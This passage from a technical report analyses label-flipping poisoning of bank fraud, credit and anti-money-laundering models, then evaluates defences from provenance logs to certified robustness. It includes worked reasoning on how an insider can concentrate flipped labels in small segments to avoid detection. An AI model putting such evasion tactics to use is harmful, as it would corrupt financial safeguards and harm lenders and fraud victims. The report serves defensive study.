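In Case A, α is 0, so the bank measures recall correctly and sees it halve. In Case B, most payments recorded as fraud are legitimate, and the model correctly lets them through, so measured recall falls to 28 percent even though true recall has risen to 75 percent.

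The bank would notice Case B at once, because the recorded fraud rate more than triples while its losses do not. It could more easily explain away the fall from 2 to 1.4 percent in Case A, since a new card-security measure might have the same effect. Fraud teams also expect their data to change. Lunghi and colleagues point out that customers' changing habits force fraud-detection systems to adapt continuously. According to Menon and colleagues, analysts cannot in general work out the true fraud rate from the labels alone, though they can estimate it if they make further assumptions about the data and the errors.

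Case A would still be easy to notice at a bank with a fixed threshold, because alerts would fall by five-sixths and investigators would have much less work. A bank that reviews a fixed number of payments would see no such drop, but in the ideal case the flips would not harm it either.

### Small segments

An attacker can do real damage with little change to the overall figures by concentrating the flipped labels in one small group of loans. Suppose a lender has 100,000 past loans, of which 3,000 defaulted. The 100,000 include 1,000 loans to small restaurants, of which 100 defaulted. If the attacker relabels 80 of those 100 defaults as repaid, the recorded default rate for restaurants falls from 10 to 2 percent, but the rate for all loans falls only from 3.00 to 2.92 percent.

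In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Jagielski, Severi and colleagues studied attacks on a chosen group in which the attacker adds mislabelled records instead of changing existing ones. They measured the loss of accuracy in that group (target damage) separately from the loss everywhere else (collateral damage). On a standard set of small photographs, 126 added records raised the error rate in one group to 74 percent, while accuracy outside it stayed similar. They found that the attack also worked on census data, which is closer in form to a bank's records. *Fragile Giants* (2024) defines a label-flipping version with the same aim of harming the group without affecting predictions outside it.

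Overall figures change mainly in response to collateral damage, so an attack that causes very little can go undetected by all of them. A report on restaurants would immediately expose the attack on the lender, because a fall from 100 defaults to 20 is far too large to be chance. But the lender has to think of producing that report, and it can't examine every possible group. If it divided its loans by 20 types of business, 12 regions and 5 loan sizes, it would have 1,200 groups with an average of 83 loans and 2.5 defaults each. Even if all the groups were equal in size and risk, about 95 would have no defaults by chance. If an attacker erased the two or three defaults in another group, that group wouldn't look unusual.

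A group of 83 loans is of limited use to the attacker, though, because a model can learn little from so few examples and may treat them like similar loans, whose labels are still correct. The attacker gains more from segments large enough for the model to learn a separate rule but small enough that nobody routinely reports on them.

A large dataset offers less protection against label poisoning than it seems to. Lunghi and colleagues doubt that even many fraudsters working together could add enough transactions to influence a fraud model, because payment systems process so many every day. This is a good reason to doubt that an outsider could lower the model's overall performance. But an attack on a narrow segment depends on the number of records in that segment, and an insider can edit existing labels without adding any records.

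### Waiting for real outcomes

Later outcomes can reveal errors that the original test missed, but they take time. If a lender starts using a poisoned credit model in January, a borrower whose first payment is due in February can't be 90 days in arrears before May. Many bad loans take much longer to fail, so a new loan book looks healthy at first whether or not the model is sound. Fraud teams usually learn the outcome within days or weeks.

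Loan outcomes may never expose false "default" labels, because these labels make the lender refuse applicants, and it can't observe whether those applicants would have repaid. False "repaid" labels lead the lender to grant bad loans, on which it eventually loses money. An attacker who wants cheap credit is therefore easier to catch in the end than one who wants to deny a competitor credit.

In AML, the bank gets little outside feedback, so it may have no useful outcome to check a decision against, whether the model flagged a transaction or cleared it. The bank can compare new decisions with new alert dispositions, but these may come from the same investigator or software that produced the false labels.

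### What it costs to stay unnoticed

Zeng and colleagues write that label-level poisoning in finance creates "stealthy and hard-to-repair misclassification", but in their own comparison they rate its stealth as only medium, compared with high for changes to features and very high for injected records. Their main example from fraud detection doesn't support the claim of stealth either. If a model's recall really fell from 88 to 47 percent, any test with correct labels would show it.

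According to NIST, attacks that aim at general damage are usually detectable from standard measures such as precision, recall and the AUC, because they make these much worse. It calls targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against". In saying that general damage is usually detectable, NIST assumes that the defender has reliable test labels. Without them, Case B would still look alarming, but partly for the wrong reasons.

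In experiments outside finance, random label flips were also rarely both harmful and hard to notice. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping 20 percent of the labels on images of handwritten digits lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 7 percentage points. The damage was spread across the classes and clearly visible in the standard measures. In one group of tests, a random forest lost at most 0.7 points, which a defender might overlook, but the damage was also small.

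*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* reports a similar pattern for one-sided flips on network-intrusion data. With 5 percent of labels flipped, apparently 5 percent of all 2,000 example records, the two models were still right 99.9 and 99.1 percent of the time. At 20 percent, one model's accuracy fell only to 98.9 percent and the other's to 88.2 percent. The results for the less accurate model varied widely over five trials, so an attacker could not have relied on that much damage.

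A backdoor attack in the same study was far more effective, though it altered features as well as labels. With only ten altered records, the models classified 96 percent and more than 99 percent of malicious traffic carrying the trigger as harmless, and their ordinary accuracy barely changed.

An attacker who can change only labels can do more widespread damage by flipping more of them, but the attack then becomes easier to notice. Suppose the recorded number of frauds in the running example normally varies by about 5 percent from year to year. The attacker could then relabel 1,000 of the 20,000 frauds without making the total look unusual. Spreading these flips evenly over all frauds would have almost no effect, since a payment would need a true fraud probability of 10.5 percent instead of 10 percent to reach the threshold. Putting them all into a segment with 1,250 frauds would remove 80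 percent of the fraud labels there, and a payment in that segment would need a probability of 50 percent. The recorded total would be the same in both cases, but concentrating the flips would make the model nearly useless in a segment that contains one-sixteenth of all frauds.

*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) found the same relationship in experiments that added records with flipped labels. Randomly chosen records cut a support vector machine's accuracy on one small cluster to 2.8 percent, almost as low as the 0 percent from an optimised attack of the same size. Random flips were less effective against larger groups, and much less effective against the whole population. The largest attack added records equal to 10.5 percent of the training set, which a bank would almost certainly notice if they all arrived at once.

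Researchers have not worked out how much damage an attacker must give up to avoid a given check. *AntiFLipper* (2025), which proposes a defence for federated learning, considers dishonest members who flip only some of their labels, or coordinate so that each stays close to the limit at which the defence stops trusting a member. It suggests that these tactics may reduce the damage but gives no bound on how much. Any bound would depend on the institution, because an attack is much harder to hide at a bank that reports fraud by merchant type every week than at one that reports a single total.

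A concentrated attack also becomes easier to notice once someone exploits it. A gang that has trained a bank's model to miss gift-card fraud profits only by committing that fraud, and each theft may prompt a cardholder to complain. If the gang steals a lot quickly, losses at one type of merchant will rise sharply. Stealing slowly can keep losses within the normal range, but then the gang earns less for the risk it took in changing the labels. Money launderers don't face this problem to the same degree, because their payments have no victim at the bank to notice them.

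## Finding changed labels and limiting their effect

A bank that suspects someone has changed its labels rarely has a clean copy to compare them with. It can instead search the data for records whose labels don't fit their features, or check the labels against evidence the attacker could not alter, such as a second investigator's opinion or the bank's own payment records. It can also train its models in ways that limit the damage from changed labels it never finds.

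### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

Paudice and colleagues proposed a defence against their own greedy attack. For each training record, their algorithm finds a chosen number of other records with the most similar features. If a large enough share of these neighbours have the same label, the record gets that label too. The bank sets the required share at half or more, and can repeat the process until no label changes. To choose the number of neighbours, the bank needs a small set of labelled cases that the attacker cannot alter, and the researchers used 100.

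With 20 percent of labels flipped, the defence brought a linear classifier's error back to about what it was with clean labels on the tumour and spam data, and to slightly above that on the handwritten digits. Without an attack, it made the classifier slightly worse, because it also relabels correctly labelled records where the two classes overlap. Paudice and colleagues expected these mistakes to affect both classes about equally. That was reasonable for their datasets, in which the smaller class made up at least 37 percent of the records, but it may not hold for fraud data, where frauds are much rarer.

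In Case A, where an attacker relabels 6,000 of 20,000 frauds as legitimate, the defence could erase the other 14,000 fraud labels. In the riskiest of the four groups of payments, 60 percent are frauds, but only 42 percent are labelled as fraud after the attack. If the algorithm compares each payment with many others in its group and follows the majority, it will relabel the whole group as legitimate. It will do the same to the other three groups, which have even fewer fraud labels. Requiring 95 percent agreement instead of a majority helps only partly. The algorithm would still erase the 5,600 fraud labels left in the two safest groups, and it would restore none of the 6,000 flipped labels, because no group has enough fraud labels.

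The defence also depends on a flipped label differing from those of its neighbours. On their curved dataset, Xiao and colleagues did the most damage by flipping labels in clusters. If an attacker relabels 80 percent of gift-card frauds as legitimate, a flipped record's nearest neighbours are mostly other gift-card payments, whose labels tend to match the false one.

### Confident learning

Confident learning checks labels against a model's predictions instead of neighbouring records. As *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) describes, it begins with cross-validation. The bank splits its data into, say, five parts and scores each part with a model trained on the other four, so that no model scores a record it was trained on. The method then estimates how often each recorded label occurs with each probable true label, and uses these estimates to flag records whose labels may be wrong.

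In the standard version, each class has its own threshold, which is the average probability the model gives that class among records labelled with it. A record is suspicious if its probability for the other class reaches that class's threshold, but its probability for the class it is labelled with is below that class's threshold. Separate thresholds adjust for models that are generally less confident about one class, which is useful when frauds are rare.

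The method can still fail, as it does in Case A, where it misses 4,200 of the 6,000 flips and only 19 percent of the 9,300 labels it flags are wrong. Payments labelled "fraud" have an average fraud score of about 0.16, and payments labelled "legitimate" have an average probability of being legitimate of about 0.988. Only the riskiest of the four groups scores above 0.16, so the method flags all 5,800 of that group's "legitimate" labels, of which 1,800 are flips and 4,000 are correct. It also flags the 3,500 "fraud" labels in the safest group, all of them correct, because the model gives those payments a 0.996 probability of being legitimate, which is above the 0.988 average.

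A bank that automatically reversed these 9,300 labels would erase more true frauds than it recovered. Investigators could still usefully review the 5,800 suspicious "legitimate" labels, since 31 percent of them are wrong, compared with 0.6 percent of all "legitimate" labels. The method is much less helpful against the gift-card attack. A gift-card payment with a 60 percent chance of fraud would score only 0.12, because the models behind the predictions learned from the false labels. The method would probably accept its "legitimate" label.

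Confident learning has given very different results in experiments on images. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), 92 to 97 percent of the labels it flagged were wrong in several comparisons, and 76 percent were wrong in another test. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested it on 40,000 scanned documents, and a human review had found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8 percent of them. Confident learning estimated the share at only 2 to 6 percent, depending on the model, and with its default settings it found less than a quarter of the bad labels. A bank that relied on such an estimate could have several times as many bad labels as it thought.

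### Tests on tabular data

*Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) cites earlier work in which the performance of even strong systems built on confident learning varied significantly across tabular datasets and types of error. The paper's own method combines several detectors and adjusts their weights to the dataset.

Eisenbürger and colleagues tested four detectors of wrong labels during the training of boosted trees. One, called AUM, compares the model's score for the recorded label with its score for the strongest alternative, averaged over recent rounds of training. If the alternative scores higher on average, AUM marks the recorded label as wrong. On census data with 10 percent of labels changed, AUM correctly classified 99.7 percent of labels as right or wrong.

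That figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. With two classes, a detector that marks a label whenever the model predicts the other class is right exactly when the model is. The trees predicted the right class for only about 86 percent of the census test cases, so the detector should have been right about as often. An earlier method reached 86.9 percent on the same data, which fits this expectation better. How the researchers introduced or counted the errors may explain the difference.

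On forest data with seven classes of very unequal size, when 10 percent of labels were wrong, the four detectors correctly classified 77 to 83 percent of labels as right or wrong, whereas marking none as wrong would have been 90 percent correct. With 30 percent of labels changed, tree models trained without correction reached 76.9 percent accuracy, and removing or relabelling the marked records lowered this to between 72.6 and 74.6 percent. On the small breast tumour dataset, the best correction raised accuracy from 90.4 to 93 percent, but this was a single run.

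Eisenbürger and colleagues warn that detectors may remove records from small classes, and they advise correcting fewer labels than the estimated number of errors. Both points matter for fraud data, where the small class is the fraud the bank wants to detect.

### Why a good detector still produces long lists

Suppose a bank had a much better detector, which flags 95 percent of changed labels and only 5 percent of correct ones. Run on the 986,000 "legitimate" labels after the attack in Case A, it would flag 5,700 of the 6,000 changed labels, but also 49,000 of the 980,000 correct ones. Only about 10 percent of the 54,700 flagged labels would be changed ones, and reviewing them all at five minutes each would take almost 4,600 hours.

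If the bank relabeled every flagged payment as fraud without reading them, it would have 68,700 fraud labels, of which 19,700, or 29 percent, would be correct. This fix would leave the fraud labels about as unreliable as the attack in Case B, where an attacker flips 5 percent of each class and 28 percent of the fraud labels are correct.

Deleting the flagged records is safer, but it doesn't undo the attack. The deleted records include 5,700 frauds, so the training data still contains too few frauds. If the detector's errors were random within each class, a payment with a true fraud probability of 0.12 would score about 0.091, which is above the 0.084 it gets after the attack but still below the bank's threshold of 0.10.

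### Blind second review

In a blind second review, an investigator judges a past case without seeing the original decision or who made it. If the two decisions differ, a third person examines the case. Unlike the detectors, this method doesn't depend on a model that may have learned from the false labels, but it requires an intact case file and a competent second investigator who isn't colluding with the first.

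A bank can check for false labels by reviewing a random sample of cases. If a share s of the labels are false, the chance that a sample of n cases contains none of them is about (1 − s)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, assuming the reviewer makes no mistakes, (1 − s)ⁿ must fall to 0.05. In Case A, s is 6,000/986,000, or 0.61 percent, so the bank would need to review about 491 cases. If only 100 of the 986,000 labels were false, it would need to review about 29,500.

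Targeted sampling is far more efficient than random sampling if the bank guesses the right segment. Suppose the gift-card segment has 50,000 payments, and the attacker has relabelled 6,000 of its 7,500 frauds as legitimate. Then 12 percent of the segment's "legitimate" labels are false, and reviewing 23 of them at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false label. A concentrated attack is therefore easy to confirm, although few overall figures would reveal it. A bank could review a few dozen cases from each of its main segments for less than the cost of one large random sample.

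Reviewers make mistakes, which matter a lot when false labels are rare. A sample of 491 cases from Case A would contain about three flipped labels on average. If the reviewer wrongly called 1 percent of legitimate payments fraudulent, about five correct labels would also be mistaken for flipped ones. Further evidence, such as a call to the cardholder, might show which labels were really flipped.

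AML offers fewer ways to settle a disagreement. In the test described earlier, bank employees judged 66 percent of cases suspicious. If two investigators each flagged that share independently, they would disagree on about 45 percent of cases even if both were honest. Those cases were unusually hard, so routine alerts should produce less disagreement. A language-model agent that reviews its own earlier decisions may produce too little disagreement, because it could repeat the same mistake.

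A fraudulent payment may be labelled "legitimate" because an attacker changed the label, an investigator misread the file or the cardholder never noticed the charge. Finding the error does not show whether it was deliberate, so the bank also has to find out how the payment got that label.

### Access logs and label provenance

Label provenance is the history of a label, including who or what assigned it, when, on what evidence, and what it was before. A bank can keep this history in a log that allows new entries but no changes to old ones, and store a copy that the staff who manage the training data cannot alter. Before each training run, a program can rebuild every label from the log and compare it with the label in the training table.

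If an intruder had changed 6,000 labels directly in that table, the comparison would list all of them. Unlike a statistical detector, it finds changed labels even when they don't look unusual, and it works as well for 100 changes as for 6,000. It would also reveal an altered conversion script, provided the program rebuilding the labels doesn't use the same script.

Comparing training labels with the log can't reveal a lie in the original entry. When a bribed investigator closes a genuine alert, the log correctly records the closure, and the training label matches it. The bank can still use the log to find unusual patterns. Suppose investigators close 92 percent of alerts on a certain type of company, but one of them has closed 495 out of 500. The expected number is 460, with a standard deviation of about six, so such an excess would be extremely unlikely by chance. The investigator may have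 received easier cases, however, so the bank would still have to reopen some of the closed alerts.

Provenance records also cover only what happened after they began. A bank that buys labels from an analytics company may be able to prove that nobody changed them after delivery, but not that they were correct when they arrived. An administrator who controls both the log and its copy could rewrite both records along with the labels.

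### Matching labels with money

A lender can check some labels against its accounts, for example by comparing each "repaid" loan with the cash it received. If an attacker relabelled 80 defaulted restaurant loans as repaid, the ledger would still show 80 unpaid balances, and a simple query would find them. The same check would find a loan falsely labelled "defaulted", because the ledger would show a full set of payments.

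Card issuers can check refunds and chargebacks against fraud labels. In Case A, if the bank had refunded the victims of all 20,000 frauds, 6,000 refunds would have no matching fraud label. Comparing totals is less reliable than matching individual cases, because refunds for one group of payments could hide missing labels in another.

This check assumes that the money records are separate from the labels and harder to change. If a collections officer can post a false payment as well as mark the loan as settled, the two records will match, and the lender would have to compare the ledger with its bank statements. The check also misses false labels on frauds that the bank blocked in time, because they cause no loss, and on frauds that the customer never noticed, because they lead to no refund. It misses false disputes too, because the bank did refund the money and its accounts support the false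 label.

Money laundering usually doesn't leave the bank short of money, because the launderer's deposits and withdrawals balance and there is no victim to refund. Reconciliation therefore works best for credit, is useful for card fraud and is nearly useless for AML.

### Training that tolerates wrong labels

A bank can also accept that some labels are wrong and train its model to depend less on any single label. It can stop training boosted trees early or replace the unbounded logistic loss with a bounded one.

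A bounded loss levels off as the model gives the recorded label a lower probability, so the most implausible labels have much less influence on the model than under the logistic loss. One family of such losses uses (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. With q at 0.5, a label that the model considers 1 percent likely produces a loss of 1.8, compared with 4.6 under the logistic loss. At 0.01 percent, the losses are 1.98 and 9.2.

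Boosted trees normally require the loss curve to bend upwards, but bounded losses don't do so everywhere. Luo and colleagues show that tree growth depends on the sum of the loss's curvature over the records in a branch, so a few records with the wrong curvature need not stop it. They also add a term for rare classes. Their method only replaces the loss function, so a bank could use it with its existing software.

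A bounded loss can also reduce the influence of true labels that look implausible. In the running example, 5,000 frauds are in a group where only about one payment in 180 is fraudulent, so a bounded loss treats their correct fraud labels much like errors. In the gift-card attack, the model soon learns to predict the false "legitimate" labels, and the surviving fraud labels look wrong. Reducing the influence of those fraud labels would help the attacker.

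TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, tolerates random label errors well. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026), its AUC did not fall when 35 percent of labels were flipped at random. *TabPFN* (2025) found that with 30 percent of labels wrong and at least 5,000 examples, the model came close to the best possible classifier. These results agree with the theory that uniform flips preserve the ranking of cases, but they give little evidence about flips chosen by an attacker.

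*Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (2026) compared one-sided label errors in both directions on tabular data and found that labelling normal cases as anomalies did more damage than the reverse. This may be partly because the same error rate creates far more wrong labels in the larger class. A fraudster, however, benefits from the less damaging error, in which fraud is labelled as normal. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) describes unnoticed fraud as one-sided noise that depends on the company and on the companies linked to it, and concludes that existing methods for noisy labels cannot fully handle it. An attacker's choice of which cases to mislabel could be just as uneven.

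### Certified robustness

All the methods so far can fail against an attacker who knows about them. A robustness certificate holds however clever the attacker is, because it is a mathematical proof that a model's prediction for a given case would stay the same no matter which labels were flipped, up to a limit of k flips. It does not show that the prediction is correct or that the labels were clean to begin with.

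The simplest certificates come from voting. The bank divides its training data into separate parts without using the labels, trains one model on each part and takes the majority decision. A flipped label can affect only the model trained on its part, so it can change at most one vote. If 80 of 100 models classify a payment as legitimate and 20 as fraudulent, 29 flips cannot change the outcome, because at least 51 votes for legitimate would remain.

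This method works with any type of model, including boosted trees, but it is poorly suited to rare events. Even a unanimous vote is certain to withstand flips only if they affect fewer than about half the parts. To certify decisions against 6,000 flips, the bank in the running example would need more than 12,000 parts, each with about 83 payments and fewer than two frauds, which is too little data to train a useful fraud model.

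Randomised smoothing bases each prediction on how a model would vote over many versions of the training data with randomly flipped labels, so that a few deliberate flips make little difference. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applied it to 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7. At 500 flips, about 4 percent of the labels, the method guaranteed correct predictions for 74.7 percent of test images, while an actual attack cut an undefended model's accuracy to 46.7 percent. The drawback was that at a single flip, the guaranteed share was 94 percent, while the undefended model still got 99 percent right.

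### Certificates for linear models

Linear models are simple enough for more direct calculations. *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression* (2022) computes exact results for a model that predicts a person's income class from census data. For about 18.6 percent of the people tested, an attacker could change the prediction by flipping 0.25 percent of the training labels. Each person might require a different set of flips, so one attack could not necessarily change all these predictions. Lenders can make such models more robust by keeping the weights on the features small, but *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (2023) found that this reduces accuracy.

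Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, study an attacker who wants a particular decision, such as approval of one loan application, but doesn't know how the victim trains its model. They define robustness as the smallest number of label flips for which some linear classifier fits all the changed labels and gives the decision the attacker wants. They prove that finding this number is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly, and they calculate bounds on it instead.

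To find the upper limit, the method adds many copies of the target case with the desired label, trains a classifier and counts the original records that the classifier gets wrong. Flipping those records' labels would make the data fit the classifier. To find the lower limit, the method splits the data into small parts, finds the exact minimum number of flips for each part and adds the results.

On a loan dataset with 11,200 training records, the average lower limit was 111 flips and the average upper limit was 3,548. On census data with 80,136 records, the averages were 87 and 2,542. The lower limit varied widely between people. For most people in the census test data it was zero, but for 5 percent it was more than 500.

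A bank's own model may change its decision after fewer flips than these limits. The definition requires a classifier that fits every label after the flips, but ordinary training accepts some errors. In the earlier example of ten borrowers ranked by debt, no single cut-off could fit all the original outcomes. Two labels would have to change before any cut-off could, even if the applicant was already going to get the desired decision. Loan data overlap in the same way, so part of the count reflects the difficulty of predicting default. A rival method that uses knowledge of the victim's model found sets averaging 42 flips for 60 percent of the loan applicants, but flipping those labels produced the desired decision less than half the time.

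### Exact certificates for neural networks

Neural networks are harder to certify because a changed label affects every later step of training. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) derived the first exact certificates for neural networks in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*. Their method relies on the fact that a very wide neural network, trained in a certain way, behaves like a support vector machine. This let them combine the attacker's choice of which labels to flip and the resulting training in one optimisation problem, which standard software can solve for small datasets.

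Researchers tested graph models, which resemble those that AML teams can use to score linked accounts, on networks of scientific papers and other public data. The training sets had only 10 or 20 labels per class. In one two-class network with 20 labels, flipping a single label limited guaranteed accuracy to 79 percent for the best model and 23 percent for a model that ignored the links. With four flips, the researchers could not certify any prediction when they considered each one separately. But an attacker must choose one set of flips for all the cases, and under that condition more than 40 percent of predictions still withstood four flips in the graph models reported.

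*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) makes the calculation much faster by restricting how closely the model may fit its training data. Each past record then casts a weighted vote for its own label, with more weight if it resembles the new case. Suppose four similar records labelled "legitimate" have weights of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, and one labelled "fraud" has a weight of 0.2. The total favours "legitimate" by 1.4. Flipping the label with the largest weight reduces this to 0.4, and also flipping one with a weight of 0.4 reduces it to −0.4. Flipping any one label therefore leaves the prediction unchanged, but flipping two can reverse it.

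On a standard set of 50,000 small photographs, the researchers could certify some correct predictions against 1,000 flipped labels, or 2 percent of the total. An earlier voting method certified none beyond 500. They also improved the voting method by calculating how many flips each model could withstand, instead of assuming that one is always enough to change a model's vote. With ten models, half of the correctly classified images were safe against 219 flips, compared with 173 for a thousand models.

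These guarantees are exact only for infinitely wide networks. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) avoid this assumption by writing every step of training into one optimisation problem. Their proof applies to specific starting weights and a specific order of training records, and they have demonstrated it only on small linear models.

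The k that researchers can certify therefore ranges from one or a few flips in small graphs to about 15 percent of the labels in the easy task of telling the digit 1 from 7. In that task, randomised smoothing still guaranteed correct predictions for 40.9 percent of the test images at 2,000 flips. On the photographs, k reached about 2 percent of the labels. That is more than the 0.6 percent changed in Case A, but in a dataset where 2 percent of payments are frauds, it would cover every fraud label. An attacker who flipped them all would leave the model with no frauds to learn from, so no useful fraud model could have a certificate that large for the payments it flags.

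### Legal and supervisory duties

The EU AI Act sets rules for training data in systems it classes as high-risk. Article 10 requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. It also covers how developers label and clean the data. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data, and names data poisoning. The Act does not specify a maximum share of wrong labels or require a particular defence.

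The high-risk list includes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals and systems that assess risks and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The creditworthiness entry explicitly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, and the list has no entry for banks' AML monitoring. The creditworthiness entry also doesn't cover models that score only companies, so these articles could require a lender to guard its labels for personal loans against poisoning, but not its labels for loans to restaurant companies. The strictest rules therefore apply to the models whose labels a firm can most easily check against payments.

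These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules for listed uses such as credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. Financial firms must already protect the integrity of data in their computer systems under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. This duty applies whether or not the AI Act classes a model as high-risk.

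In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, in 2011. They called on banks to assess the quality and relevance of their data, have people independent of the developers test each model, and compare predictions with actual outcomes. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital. The regulator expects these banks to show that their development data suit the model's purpose and represent the cases the model will be used on. Neither document prescribes a test for deliberately changed labels. An independent validator who uses the bank's recorded outcomes could follow the normal procedure and still approve a poisoned model.

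## How long the errors last

An error caused by changed labels may last only until the bank retrains the model, if the false labels are no longer in the data. If they are still there, the next model learns the same error. A model's decisions also influence which labels the bank records next, so the error can carry over into new data.

Zeng and colleagues don't separate these senses. They write that poisoned associations become encoded in a model's weights, which makes them "notoriously difficult to isolate and remove", so the losses last as long as the model is in use. This reasoning applies only to the existing model, since retraining from scratch discards the old weights. Their account of label poisoning includes no test of a repair, and their comparison table lists biases that survive repeated updates in the entry for injected records, not the one for changed labels.

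False labels can affect several successive models. Suppose a bank retrains its fraud model every January on the previous three years of payments, with equal numbers of payments and frauds in each year. An attacker relabels 60 percent of the frauds from 2025 as legitimate. The models of January 2026, 2027 and 2028 all learn from these labels, and 20 percent of the frauds in each model's training data are labeled legitimate. If the bank flags payments with a predicted fraud probability above 10 percent, then until January 2029 it will flag only those with a true probability above 12.5 percent. Retraining every week would not end the error sooner, because the false labels would stay in the data just as long.

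### Which errors correct themselves

Whether new labels correct an old error depends on whether it made customers look too safe or too risky. Suppose a lender lends to any type of business whose recorded default rate is below 5 percent. Of its 1,000 loans to restaurants, 100 defaulted, but an attacker relabels 80 of those defaults as repaid. The recorded rate falls to 2 percent, so the lender makes another 1,000 restaurant loans. About 100 of them default, and this time the lender records the defaults correctly. They cost it money, but they also raise the recorded rate to about 6 percent (120 defaults in 2,000 loans), so it stops lending to restaurants.

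Now suppose the lender has also made 1,000 loans to bakeries, of which 30 defaulted, and the attacker relabels 70 repaid loans as defaults. The recorded default rate rises from 3 to 10 percent and the lender stops lending to bakeries, so it gets no new bakery loans that could contradict the false labels. When the old loans drop out of the training data, the lender will have no bakery loans to learn from.

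*How Costly is Noise?* (2021), a study of consumer credit, partly fills this gap by looking at how refused applicants later handled other credit. A baker refused a loan by one lender may still repay a credit card from another, but there is no such record for applicants whom every lender refuses. In *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), a model labels refused applicants, who are then added to the training data. This method outperformed earlier ones on a real credit dataset. But if the lender in the example used it, the model would probably label refused bakeries as defaulters, adding new false labels to the old ones.

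The table compares the two directions of error in the three settings.

| | Model wrongly lets a case through | Model wrongly stops or flags a case |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | The borrower defaults, and the lender records it | The lender never learns whether the applicant would have repaid |
| Card fraud | The cardholder usually reports the fraud | The customer can confirm that the payment was genuine |
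| AML | Nobody reports the laundering, so the bank records it as legitimate | An investigator reads the alert and can close it |

The longer-lasting errors are false "defaulted" labels in credit and false "legitimate" labels in AML. Card fraud has the best feedback for correcting both false "fraud" and false "legitimate" labels.

### A toy model of laundering labels

A simple model shows how missed laundering can renew an error. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast for any bank.

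Suppose a model trained on correct labels would give true launderers scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. The bank flags every case that scores above 0.2, so it would catch 80 percent of the launderers. Each year it trains a new model on only the previous year's labels. Investigators judge every flagged case correctly, and the bank labels all other cases legitimate.

Let k be the share of true laundering cases that have the right label. If the false labels are spread evenly over these cases, the learned score is k times the clean score, as in the earlier formula for one-sided flips. The bank catches a launderer only if the clean score is above 0.2/k, so:

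share detected = 1 − 0.2/k

If k is 0.2 or less, the bank detects no launderers. Only the launderers it detects get the right label, so the share detected this year becomes next year's k. The table shows the percentage of launderers detected for four starting values of k.

| | k = 1 (no attack) | k = 0.5 | k = 0.28 | k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 80 | 60 | 29 | 20 |
| Year 2 | 75 | 67 | 30 | 0 |
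| Year 3 | 73 | 70 | 33 | 0 |
| Year 6 | 72 | 72 | 60 | 0 |

If an attacker relabels half the cases, detection recovers to about 72 percent, but relabelling three-quarters ends detection permanently. Detection is steady when next year's k equals this year's, which gives k² − k + 0.2 = 0, with solutions of about 0.276 and 0.724. Detection moves towards 72 percent if k starts above 0.276 and falls to zero if it starts below. Even without an attack, detection slips from 80 to 72 percent because the cases the model misses become false labels.

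The collapse depends on the assumption that false labels lower all scores by the same proportion. But the launderers that a model misses are mostly those with low clean scores. A model flexible enough to learn this would still score the obvious cases correctly but score the others near zero. Detection would then neither recover nor fall further, staying at 60 percent after the attack that leaves k at 0.5 and at 20 percent after the attack that leaves it at 0.25.

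The collapse also requires a fixed threshold, since a team that always reads the top 4 percent of cases uses only the ranking, not the scores themselves. Banks also have fixed rules that raise alerts whatever the model's score, and these would supply some correct labels. A bank would surely notice if its model stopped raising alerts altogether, but it might not notice if alerts stopped for one type of company among hundreds. The collapse is therefore more plausible within a segment than across a whole bank.

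### Random reviews of unflagged cases

A bank can break the loop by having investigators review some cases that the model did not flag. Suppose they review a random 10 percent of these each year and always recognise laundering when they see it. Starting from k = 0.25, the model detects 20 percent of launderers in the first year. Investigators find a tenth of the other 80 percent, so 28 percent of launderers get the right label. Detection rises to 29 percent in the second year and 44 percent in the third, and eventually settles at about 74 percent.

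A model that has already collapsed won't recover if the bank simply adds these labels to the training data. With no alerts, the reviews find only 10 percent of launderers, so k is 0.1 and no launderer can score above 0.1. The bank has to treat the reviewed cases as a sample of all the unflagged ones, which it can do by counting each reviewed case ten times in training and leaving out the unflagged cases it didn't review. The labels then represent the whole population correctly on average, and detection returns to 80 percent the next year. Even if investigators recognised only half the laundering in the sample, k would be 0.5 and detection 60 percent.

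The bank could review 1 percent of unflagged cases and count each a hundred times, but laundering is rare. If 1,000 of a million transactions were laundering and the model flagged none of them, a 1 percent sample would contain 10,000 transactions and about 10 cases of laundering. By chance, that number could easily range from 4 to 16, so the next model would be unreliable. At five minutes per case, the reviews would also take over 800 hours.

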